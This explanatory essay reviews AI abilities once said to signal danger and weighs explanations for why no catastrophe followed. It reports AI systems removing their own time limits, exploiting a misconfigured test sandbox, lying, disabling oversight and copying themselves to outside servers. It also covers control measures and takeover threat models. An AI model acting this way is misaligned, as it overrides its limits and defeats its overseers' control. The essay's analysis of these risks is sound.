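# AI abilities once said to signal danger that arrived without catastrophe

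## Past claims about which AI abilities would be dangerous

For almost as long as people have worked on artificial intelligence (AI), some of them have named abilities that would make a machine dangerous or show that a dangerous machine was close. They said this of machines that could hold a conversation, write programs, copy themselves to other computers or prove the Riemann hypothesis, long the most famous open problem in mathematics. Most of these abilities now exist, and no catastrophe has followed. "Catastrophe" here means that AI systems, acting against their developers' wishes, kill people on a mass scale or take control from humanity for good. It excludes the lesser harms that AI systems have done. Writers on AI risk disagree about why no catastrophe has happened, and their explanations lead them to expect quite different things from the next ability on the list.

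In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander recalled that in 2010 it was easy to say what a dangerous AI would do. It would lie to users to achieve its goals and do things its creators had never programmed and did not want. It would edit its own code to gain power, or hack its way out of its testing environment.

By 2024 Alexander could point to a mild case of each. Chatbots made up facts and journal references. Alexander counts this as lying because training had rewarded them for pleasing human raters, and researchers who isolate the concept of honesty inside a model find that it in some sense "knows" the statement is false. Microsoft's Bing chatbot professed love to a New York Times reporter and tried to break up the reporter's marriage. An automated research system from the Japanese startup Sakana removed a time limit from its own code. OpenAI's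 o1 model, nicknamed Strawberry, got around the restrictions of a badly built test environment to reach a file. Few people were alarmed, since Bing looked like buggy software and the rest looked like quirks of training or setup. Alexander concluded that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it", which makes a red line hard to draw. Yet Alexander could not call the calm mistaken, because nobody should conclude from a fake journal reference that GPT-4 has turned evil.

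Alexander's list is imprecise evidence about past predictions, though. It names no authors and cites no texts from 2010, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone expected the mild cases to be alarming, or only the severe ones. The phrase "lie to users", for example, covers both a chatbot that invents a footnote and an AI that deceives its operators to avoid being switched off. To learn anything from the absence of catastrophe since then, one has to check what particular claims predicted.

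### Three kinds of claim

A sufficiency claim holds that an AI with a given ability would be able, and likely, to cause a catastrophe. Information Age quotes a speaker who comes close to making such a claim. The speaker argued that once an AI can spread itself around the world's networks, trying to shut it down is hopeless: "It has escaped in the instant that it is invented." Suppose, for illustration, that this means a 90% chance of catastrophe within a year of such a system's arrival, and a similar chance in each later year. Someone who starts out 50% confident in the claim, and who expects no catastrophe if it is false, should lower that confidence to about 9% after one year without catastrophe and 1% after two. The absence of catastrophe is therefore strong evidence against claims like this, provided that the ability really has arrived.

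A weaker kind of claim holds that an ability's arrival shows dangerous AI is near, even if the ability itself does no harm. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and noted sceptic of AI risk, listed such warning signs in MIT Technology Review in 2020 and compared them to canaries in a coal mine. According to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post with notes on the article, the signs were programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited language tests such as Winograd schemas (sentences where the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to).

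If no catastrophe follows soon after a warning sign, that is only weak evidence that the sign was wrong. Suppose a valid sign means a 5% chance of catastrophe in each later year. A reader who starts with even odds that the sign is valid would still put the chance at about 49% after one quiet year and 37% after ten. A better test is to ask whether the sign was a good one in the first place, and people did ask this. In the LessWrong discussion around *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, one writer objected that human-level scores on Winograd schemas would be much less impressive than fooling an expert judge in open conversation, because the format is so narrow.

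A precautionary threshold is an ability level at which a developer or government promises extra safeguards without predicting disaster. Anthropic and OpenAI have published such thresholds since 2023. For example, a company might promise to guard a model more tightly once the model can copy itself to other machines. A year without catastrophe is about equally likely whether the extra safeguards prevented one or were unnecessary, so it is very weak evidence about whether the threshold was justified. Near misses would be better evidence, as would tests that researchers run with the safeguards switched off.

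### Who said what about six abilities

Conversation has the longest history. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing offered the imitation game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", a question about thought, not danger. His remark that we should expect machines "to take control" at some stage comes from a separate talk in 1951. Etzioni made the stronger claim that the full Turing test was useless as an early warning, because by the time a machine passed it, the warning would come too late. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had reported a related view that a machine with a human adult's grasp of language would have general human-level intelligence or be very close to it. GPT-4.5 decisively passed the Turing test in 2025, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, and this barely made the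 news.

Exams are an odder case, because no well-known author seems to have argued that a machine able to pass the bar exam would go on to destroy civilisation. The same magazine essay recalls that GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, and guesses that people in the 1990s "may well have armed the nukes" if they had seen today's systems, but that is a joke about the public mood in 1995.

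The worry about programming was real and had a mechanism behind it. *The case for halting AI development* summarises a 2023 interview with Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk. Tegmark said safety researchers had long advised against teaching AI to write code, because that is the first step towards AI that improves itself. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Researchers had also advised against connecting AI to the internet and teaching it to manipulate people. Developers had done all three by the time of the interview. But the process Tegmark described starts with a machine that already has general human-level intelligence and takes it far above that level, and popular retellings tend to omit this starting point.

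Long unsupervised work appears in the old literature mostly as part of something larger. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, lists six "superpowers" that would matter for an AI trying to take control of the world:

- improving its own intelligence
- strategy, meaning the pursuit of distant goals against opposition
- social manipulation
- hacking
- technology research
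- making money

This is about as close as a serious author comes to claiming that an ability is sufficient for danger, but the claim is conditional. Bostrom measured each superpower relative to the abilities of other agents, so a program that hacks better than anyone alive in 2014 does not have the hacking superpower if the defenders run equally good programs.

By November 2026, *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) could describe Anthropic's model Claude as trustworthy enough to leave alone on a computer for weeks. Working for weeks on an assigned problem is still far from outmanoeuvring people who are trying to stop the model.

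The strongest statement about self-copying appeared in Information Age, but even that speaker also said that we should prepare and think about control, which would be pointless if escape made the outcome certain. In an early account of real attempts, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2025) reported that models in tests from late 2024 sometimes resisted human control by lying, disabling oversight and even copying themselves to external servers, though they were not yet capable enough to get away with it.

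The Riemann hypothesis is on the list because of a parable in which an AI assigned to prove it converts the whole solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity along the way. LessWrong's reference page traces the story to *Creating Friendly AI*, which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2001, and possibly to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky before that. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, credits Bostrom's book with a version of it. The harm in the parable comes from an immensely powerful machine with one goal and no reason to stop, not from the proof itself. The theorem became a milestone only later. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces a post in which Yudkowsky then called it the canary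 that people had named in advance, while allowing that one could call the result "not immediately deadly right now". Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that four machine checks of the proof finished without errors the day after the announcement.

| Ability | Who said what, and when | Kind of claim | Arrival | Popular version against the text |
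|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Turing, 1950: a stand-in for "can machines think?" Etzioni, 2020: passing comes too late to serve as a warning | Turing: none about danger. Etzioni: warning sign | 2025 (GPT-4.5) | Popular version stronger; no known sufficiency claim |
| Exams | No known prediction of danger | None | 2023 (GPT-4, simulated bar exam) | Popular version stronger; no known sufficiency claim |
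| Programming | Tegmark, 2023: first step towards self-improving AI | Warning sign | Under way by 2023 | Popular version stronger |
| Long unsupervised work | Bostrom, 2014: strategy, as one of six superpowers. Developers, from 2023: thresholds for autonomy | Part of a sufficiency claim; precautionary threshold | 2026, weeks at a time (Snider) | No known claim that this ability suffices alone |
| Self-copying | Speaker in Information Age: escape is instant. Developers, from 2023: thresholds | Popular sufficiency claim; precautionary threshold | Attempts in tests, late 2024 (Salib) | No known sufficiency claim by a serious author |
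| Riemann hypothesis | Yudkowsky, 2001, and Bostrom, 2014: a parable about goals. Yudkowsky later: a canary | Parable; later a warning sign | 20 November 2026 | Popular version stronger |

The absence of catastrophe so far is evidence mainly against versions of these claims that serious authors did not make. It is weaker evidence against the claims that certain abilities are warning signs. Bostrom's claim about six superpowers remains untested, since it concerns an AI that has all six at once, measured against everyone else's abilities.

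### Ability, disposition and access

An ability can also arrive without catastrophe because the system lacks the disposition or the access to cause one. Disposition is what the system tends to do given the chance, and access is what people have let it use, such as files, networks, money or laboratory equipment. A catastrophe of the kind defined above requires enough ability, disposition and access in the same system at the same time. Claims about dangerous abilities usually take the disposition and the access for granted.

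One of Alexander's two main cases is Sakana's system, which proposes changes to a computer program, tests them and writes up the results as a scientific paper. It was not very good at this; by Alexander's reading, an AI reviewer accepted one paper in eighty. When the system ran over its time limit, it deleted the limit. Jimmy Koppel, who looked into the details, traced this to the system's coding tool, which shows a language model an error message and prompts it for a fix. The error was that time had run out, and the model fixed it. Nobody had tried to stop the system from changing its own code. The system had plenty of access but modest ability, and there was no sign that it wanted more time.

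OpenAI's testers asked o1 to break into a protected file, but they had set up the test environment wrongly and the file was out of reach. The model found a misconfigured part of the testers' own system and used it to start a new environment that contained what it needed. OpenAI called the behaviour benign, but also said it showed "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals call for the same means, such as more resources. The behaviour did at least roughly fit that idea, since the model gained more access when it was blocked from its goal. But the testers had set the goal, their misconfiguration had left the access open, and the same evaluation found that o1 could solve some high-school hacking challenges and no college-level ones.

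The models that Salib described had a more worrying disposition but, in 2024, too little ability to act on it. Snider argues that this had reversed two years later, when Claude had superhuman ability in mathematics but stuck to the problem it had. It did not steer Alpöge towards an easier one or break into a university's computers to look for somebody else's solution. Snider adds that security measures would probably have caught a break-in anyway. This is somewhat encouraging, but the evidence is largely a lack of bad news from a single project. If Snider is right that Claude's good behaviour was real, then both its disposition and the limits on its access were preventing harm, and we cannot tell from the outcome alone which mattered more.

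### The competing explanations

Writers have offered seven explanations of this record, several of which could be true together. The first is that abilities such as conversation and passing exams need much less general intelligence than people had supposed, so a machine can have them without being dangerous. Another is that people overestimated the danger itself, and even very capable AI does not tend towards catastrophe. Some say that AI systems have lacked lasting goals of their own and agency, the capacity to pursue a goal through many steps over a long time in varied and changing circumstances. Others argue that AI now helps to write better AI, but this self-improvement has not yet accelerated out of control. Developers and some of their critics say that safeguards (training, monitoring and restrictions) kept capable systems from doing harm. Pessimists reply that the dangerous level of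 ability still lies ahead, and that the lack of catastrophe so far proves little. Finally, some suspect that the tests were reasonable and the machines passed them, but people then changed the tests to avoid the conclusion.

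## The view that the abilities needed less general intelligence than supposed

On this view, the forecasters were right to fear general intelligence but misjudged which tasks require it. General intelligence is, roughly, the capacity to handle almost any intellectual task that a person can, including unfamiliar ones. A person who can talk sensibly about law, grief and football almost always has it, so people took fluent talk as a sign of general intelligence. When machines learned to talk, they had only part of that capacity. On this account, no catastrophe followed because the general intelligence people feared had not yet arrived.

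Sceptics of AI risk often argue that these abilities needed less general intelligence than supposed. In Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On*, published in 2024, one of them called ChatGPT a "zombie librarian", extremely useful but no existential risk, and pointed out that few people see a threat to humanity in superhuman chess or arithmetic. The sceptic also thought that ChatGPT had passed one of Bostrom's milestones by being an "oracle", a system that answers questions, but Bostrom was worried about superintelligent oracles, and the ChatGPT of 2024 was not superintelligent. Much of the essay also rests on the claim that machines have no feelings. The argument about general intelligence does not need that claim, since a machine might feel nothing and still be able to do everything a person can. Somebody who expects AI to kill everyone can also accept the argument, and expect the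 danger to come when AI gains the other abilities that make up general intelligence.

### Conversation

In 1950, Turing predicted that in about fifty years a machine would play the imitation game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. He gave his reasons for expecting machines to take control in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester. He argued that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other.

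Taken together, the two texts seem to imply that a machine that wins the imitation game would be on its way to taking control, but Turing did not draw that conclusion in either of them. It requires the further premise that a machine that talks like a person can also do most other things a person can. Later researchers supplied such a premise with the idea of an AI-complete task, one that only a machine with full human-level intelligence could do.

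LessWrong's *AI-complete* credits the term to the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo, who modelled it on "NP-complete" from the theory of computation. A problem is NP-complete when its solutions are quick to check and every other problem with quickly checkable solutions can be efficiently converted into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them. The comparison is loose, because computer scientists prove NP-completeness by writing down the conversion, and nobody wrote one down for turning the task of running a laboratory into a translation task. Some researchers have tried to define the AI-complete class mathematically, but most people use the term just to convey that something is very hard. The Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang, glosses it as "just too hard". As of 2003, its entry gave as evidence that every attempt to solve language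 or vision as a separate problem had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" it seemed to need.

The supposition that these abilities needed general intelligence had a better argument behind it than machines' past failures. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence*, as it stood in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT appeared, used the example of translation. A translator has to read and write two languages, follow the author's argument, know what the text is about and reproduce what the author meant. This seems to call for literacy, reason, knowledge and social intelligence at once.

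As Bostrom reported the idea in *Superintelligence*, an AI with an adult's grasp of language would be "but a very short step" from doing everything else, if it could not do so already. Spelled out, and joined to Turing's fear, the inference runs like this:

1. A machine converses as well as a human adult.
2. To converse that well, it must understand language as well as an adult does.
3. Understanding language that well takes reasoning, knowledge of the world and social sense, which between them make up most of general intelligence.
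4. So the machine has general human-level intelligence or very nearly has it.
5. A machine at that level would soon go far beyond people, and could then take control.

Steps 2 and 3 are generalisations from people. People who converse well understand what they are talking about, and they draw on reason, knowledge and social sense to do it. This does not show how much of each a machine needs, or whether it can make up for having little of one by having far more of another. A language model is trained on more text than anybody could read in many lifetimes, and what it learns from that text can substitute for a good deal of reasoning.

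Chess was already a reason to be cautious about assuming that a problem is AI-complete. Bostrom had noted a page or so earlier that people once had reason to think a grandmaster-level program would need a high degree of general intelligence, but a fairly simple algorithm turned out to be enough. In *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a 2014 online discussion of the chapter, one participant said its weakest argument was the way Bostrom took AI-completeness for granted.

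The best evidence on step 2 comes from the Turing test that GPT-4.5 passed in 2025. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Everyone played four games as interrogator and four as the human witness. After exclusions there were 1,023 games, with a median length of only eight messages.

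Jones and Bergen tested the models with two sets of instructions. The basic set told a model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it useful background such as recent news. The "persona" set also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules.

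| System | Instructions | Games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Basic | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 36% |
| ELIZA | None (fixed rules) | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was prompted to adopt a persona, interrogators correctly identified the human only 27% of the time. They would have scored 50% if they could not tell the difference, so they picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than the actual human. Turing had hoped interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time. A follow-up with 205 people and fifteen minutes per game gave similar results. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games and Llama again in 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%.

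This is a real pass, but it required little of the intelligence Turing had in mind. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while interrogators made small talk in 61% and asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in half. Interrogators took not knowing something as a sign that a witness was human, because they assumed an AI would know it. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego news release about the study, Bergen said that the traits that won games were not the mathematical and logical intelligence Turing had probably imagined.

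I think two comparisons in the table are more informative than the headline figure. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA at nearly everything, yet with basic instructions it did no better. GPT-4.5 doubled its score when it was given a paragraph about slang and shyness, which can hardly have doubled its general intelligence. ELIZA scored as well as it did partly because some interrogators thought it too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, which is further evidence that the verdicts depended heavily on manner.

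Jones and Bergen argue against the view that the models won by superficial tricks. They say that style alone can make a model fail but is not enough for it to win, because it has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. This is a fair point about social skill, but it does not show that a model with that skill would also be capable of laboratory science or military strategy, which step 3 would require.

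A defender of the AI-complete argument can reasonably reply that understanding language as well as an adult is much harder than exchanging eight messages of small talk. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest tests lasting hours, with expert interrogators or prizes for correct verdicts. If "understanding" covers everything one can ask in words, then step 3 is true almost by definition, because one can put nearly any intellectual problem into words. But then the argument is useless as a warning, because we could only confirm that a machine understood language in this sense by confirming that it could already do the rest. Etzioni similarly complains that the full Turing test comes too late. If we instead mean the conversational ability that machines have visibly acquired, step 2 is the premise that failed, because convincing talk did not need an adult's full understanding.

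People who worry a great deal about AI have made a similar concession about the order in which its abilities arrived. Rob Bensinger handles communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. He wrote that he was surprised, and would not say MIRI had predicted, that AI would largely master language years before it could match the best mathematicians or scientists. That order counts against language being AI-complete, because an AI-complete task should not be solved years before the others.

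It is narrower than critics sometimes make it, though. By Bensinger's account MIRI mostly avoided predicting the path at all, on the grounds that the journey is harder to predict than the destination. One early prediction did fail, namely that adding computing power without deep new insights was unlikely to be what got AI there. And MIRI's fear never depended on machines being bad at language. Its early research agenda was about machines clever enough to understand their designers' intentions and still not act on them. (Whether models' good grasp of human values makes them easier to align, as Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* suggests, is a separate dispute.)

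Others made the mistaken inference as the abilities appeared. In *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023* (2023), a blogger recalled seeing GPT-3 do very well on tasks that language researchers had recently considered equivalent to general AI, and concluding that it was most of the way to general AI. By the time GPT-4 was out, the blogger called this naive, since the models could in theory do some jobs 80 to 90% of the time but dropped goals and invented things too often to be reliable.

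### Exams

Exams are a clearer example than conversation because we know quite precisely what they are meant to measure. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the test most American states use to license lawyers. OpenAI placed the score at around the 90th percentile, a figure that was widely reported.

In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Eric Martínez (2024) found that GPT-4's reported percentile was much too high. It appeared to be based on a comparison with people who sat the exam in Illinois in February, many of whom had failed the previous July and who, as a group, score well below average. Compared with a July group, GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile overall and at about the 48th on the essays. Among people sitting the exam for the first time, Martínez estimated that it scored at the 62nd percentile overall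 and the 42nd on essays. Among those who passed, and so were entitled to practise, it scored at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on essays.

GPT-4 still passed comfortably after the correction. It did best on the multiple-choice questions and worst on the written part, which is closer to a lawyer's work.

Employers could have learned less about GPT-4 than about a law graduate from a bar exam score, even a perfect one. An exam uses a small sample of work to judge how someone would handle a much larger amount that nobody has time to watch. This works for people because examiners can safely assume many other abilities. A candidate who can learn the rules of evidence can almost certainly also remember on Thursday what a client asked for on Monday, notice that a page is missing from a contract, and phone somebody to ask for it. The exam leaves these abilities out because nearly every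 candidate has them, so testing them would not help to rank candidates. Nobody had checked whether the same connection held for a system that had learned from an enormous amount of text, including legal text. A high score was therefore rather weak evidence that GPT-4 had the abilities examiners assumed, though it was good evidence that it could answer bar exam questions.

### The pause letter of March 2023

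Eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures, including early ones from the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. The letter is the closest thing to a public alarm about GPT-4's level of ability, and people now sometimes cite it as a failed prediction.

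The letter's assertions were fairly modest. It stated that AI with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity, and that current systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". It raised the frightening possibilities as questions, asking whether we should automate away all the jobs, develop minds that might eventually outnumber and replace us, and "risk loss of control of our civilization". It called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not.

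No major lab announced such a pause, though Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that April that the company was not yet training GPT-5. By the end of 2024 several companies were selling models better than the original GPT-4, and none had caused a catastrophe. This counts against the view that a model slightly stronger than GPT-4 would probably be lethal, but the letter did not predict that. Its use of GPT-4 as the limit was closer to a precaution. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, and even his prediction that everyone would die was about superhumanly intelligent AI.

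The letter's claim that current systems were becoming human-competitive at general tasks is the one most open to criticism. The signatories had some grounds for it, including exam scores. On the view that these tasks needed less general intelligence than supposed, the signatories read too much into those scores, and later measurements of ordinary paid work suggest that they did.

### Paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that professionals had already been paid to complete. In October 2025, two and a half years after GPT-4 passed the bar exam, the best agent's work was at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of the projects. The agents of 2025 were much stronger than GPT-4, so anyone who had inferred general competence from the exam should have expected a far higher figure.

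Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a very different figure, 41.3%, for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 still failed on most projects, in a year when AI systems were solving famous open problems in mathematics. A human mathematician of that standard might be a poor animator, but would not usually hand in work that falls short across such a range of everyday jobs after being given the tools and the brief.

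In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

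GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. So the bar exam problem remains, since two models can still look alike on tests and differ a good deal at work. On the other hand, 82% is not far short of an employee, and one research group's tasks are a small and peculiar sample. Epoch's result is good evidence that the models' abilities are still uneven, but weaker evidence about how much ability they still lack.

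### Whether this explains only a delay

The obvious problem for this view is the speed of these changes. In October 2025 the best agent on the Remote Labor Index succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later the best agent succeeded on about 41%, a 27-fold rise in the odds of success. Another rise like that would bring the success rate to about 95% by the end of 2027. Two other leading models scored 21%, and repeating their rise from 2.5% would bring them to about 73%. Two data points are too few to establish a trend, and the remaining projects may well be the hard ones, but it would be rash to plan on the gap lasting long.

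Bostrom's "very short step" looks better in this light. He never said how long the step would take. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three years and eight months after GPT-4's release and about six and a half years after GPT-3's. That is long enough to show that language and top-level mathematics are different problems, and for Bensinger to be surprised by the order. But it is quite short compared with the seven decades between Turing's paper and a machine that could hold a conversation. The AI-complete argument may have been wrong that the abilities arrive together, but roughly right that much of the rest was near once machines could handle language.

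If so, the view explains why nothing terrible happened in 2023, when machines could talk and pass exams, but gives little reason to feel safe about 2028. Its supporters could make it more testable by naming in advance the ability that does require general intelligence, though this is hard to do. Otherwise they can say that each new ability evidently needed less than people thought, which could be either a fair revision or a way of moving the goalposts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *On being wrong about AI* that even with hindsight he knew of no principle by which he should have predicted what happened, since nobody understands deep learning well enough to say which abilities will emerge at which scale.

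One participant in the *Superintelligence Reading Group* thought coding and debugging would not require general intelligence, but deciding what a program needs to do would require at least human-like capacity. This guess fits fairly well with Epoch's models, which could carry out an analysis but struggled to tell which findings mattered. Other writers think the missing piece is agency more than intelligence.

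Another participant in the same discussion wrote that systems that are "quite deficient in some ways, relative to people, may still be extremely dangerous", so checking whether a machine can do everything a person can is the wrong test. I think this is right. It limits how much reassurance anyone should take from a low score on office work, and more data on freelance work will not settle the problem. A machine that cannot edit a video to a client's satisfaction might still be very good at breaking into networks or manipulating people. The Turing test measures one such skill, since the model has to make somebody believe a falsehood. Jones and Bergen showed that models can do this for fifteen minutes with strangers who are on their guard. They suggest that tests of an hour or more would better show whether a model could sustain a deception long enough to carry out a serious fraud or infiltration.

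## The view that the danger itself was overestimated

Even a serious fraud is far less harmful than mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Some sceptics expect AI to become about as capable as the pessimists predicted, but think the pessimists were wrong about what would follow. In the usual account of catastrophe, an AI comes to pursue something its developers never intended, then gains so much power that nobody can stop it. If the first step has a 50% chance of happening, and the second has a 50% chance given the first, the risk is 25%. Halving both chances lowers it to about 6%. Fairly modest good news about each step can therefore reduce the total risk a lot, in which case years without catastrophe are roughly what one should expect.

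### Did alignment prove easier than predicted?

Alignment is the work of getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 had made part of this work look easier than MIRI used to claim. That part, which MIRI called the value identification problem, is giving a computer an explicit function that scores any outcome accurately enough that a powerful machine could safely maximise the score. An AI that understands human values very well might still not give us such a function, because it might lie about them or say nothing. Even if we had the function, we might not know how to make an AI care about it.

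MIRI's older writing did treat this as a serious obstacle. In an essay by Yudkowsky, a genie asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building can do it by hurling her out, because the wish left out nearly everything the person cared about. Nate Soares, a senior figure at MIRI, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

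Unlike the broom, GPT-4 generally does what people mean. Its judgments about which outcomes are good or bad are about as sensible as an ordinary person's, and anyone can read and check them. Barnett therefore expected that developers could soon ask a successor of GPT-4 to judge outcomes they described, and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". This would not make any AI care about those judgments, and Barnett did not say it would.

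Barnett guesses that MIRI expected trouble partly because it did not foresee that machines would master language so early, which Bensinger admits. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised someone else's remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that had been right, machines would have understood us only shortly before they became dangerous, too late for anyone to use their understanding for alignment.

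Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misunderstood the genie example. Yudkowsky had always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgements easily. He said the complexity of wishes mattered because developers would have to put all of it into the AI's preferences, and they had no reliable way to put even a simple goal there. He compared GPT-4's good answers to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, because he saw them as progress on a part of the problem that was never very hard.

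Soares also objected that knowing you should call an ambulance for a woman in labour does not tell you which futures would still be good if a superintelligence pushed towards them as hard as it could. Soares doubted that ordinary people could directly name anything safe to optimise that hard, so a machine that matches their moral judgement would not be enough. Another participant asked why GPT-4 was better news than a telephone, since a programmer could also tell a machine to ring somebody and ask what is good. Others answered that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas developers could build a language model into the system that makes the decisions.

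Barnett answered that MIRI was rebutting the wrong claim. He had said outright in the post that MIRI never expected AI to misunderstand human values. His claim was that MIRI had thought it would be hard both to write down the function and to get an AI to care about it, and that the first now looked easier. He also thought it unfair to demand better-than-human judgement, because the genie essay had described the missing information as the judgements "you would make".

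The old texts partly support both sides. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out the operators' full intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks. Soares said in the 2017 talk that the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and correctly connecting the optimiser to the result. So Barnett is right that stating our values was a large part of the problem as MIRI then described it. But the agenda also warned that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals must still "be deliberately constructed to pursue them", the same point Yudkowsky made in the dispute six years later. It also proposed that machines learn values from data, which is roughly how GPT-4 learned to give good answers.

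In many of the best-known parables, including the one about the Riemann hypothesis, a machine wrecks the world by taking an instruction too literally. That now looks much less likely, but a machine could still understand an instruction perfectly and do something else. The models in Salib's account that lied and disabled oversight could presumably have explained why people would object to what they did. If GPT-4 was not enough of an agent to want anything, as some in the exchange thought, its good behaviour is also weaker evidence about what an AI will care about.

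How reassuring this is depends on where one thought the difficulty lay. Soares puts the "lion's share" of it in pointing an AI at any chosen goal at all, so he has little reason to become more hopeful. Readers have quite a lot of reason to if they mainly worried that an AI would follow its instructions too literally, like the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice".

### Does ability bring power?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect it to have large effects, but over decades.

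They distinguish the methods that researchers invent, such as language models, from the products that companies build with them, and both from the slow process of people changing how they work. Each stage has its own limits on speed. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because the gains came only when factory owners rebuilt their factories around production lines. Testing is also slow where mistakes can cause serious harm. A program called AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because they could not safely learn by trial and error on the road. New drugs and economic policies require experiments on people, and societies will not let AI developers expand those experiments as fast as they like.

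One of their examples shows why hospitals are right to be slow to adopt AI. The software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the test results partly reflected what doctors already knew.

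The argument about catastrophe is separate from the one about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and think people owe theirs to technology more than to intelligence. Many safety researchers doubt that anyone can keep power from a sufficiently capable AI, so they try to give it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep power from it, mostly through ordinary engineering. Operators can give each system only the access its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible and have it shut off automatically when it crosses a preset limit.

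Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to catch bad systems early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they put it in charge of anything important. An AI that behaved well until it had power would not be caught this way. They regard such deception as an important engineering problem, and say developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it.

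The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, replied that the boldest adopters determine how quickly AI is adopted, even if hospitals are cautious. Two days before the group began its reply, the chatbot on the social network X had received an untested update, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. Doctors and lawyers had started using chatbots largely without waiting for their institutions. In the group's scenario, the most important adopters are AI labs, governments and armed forces, and Narayanan and Kapoor had explicitly excluded military AI from their analysis.

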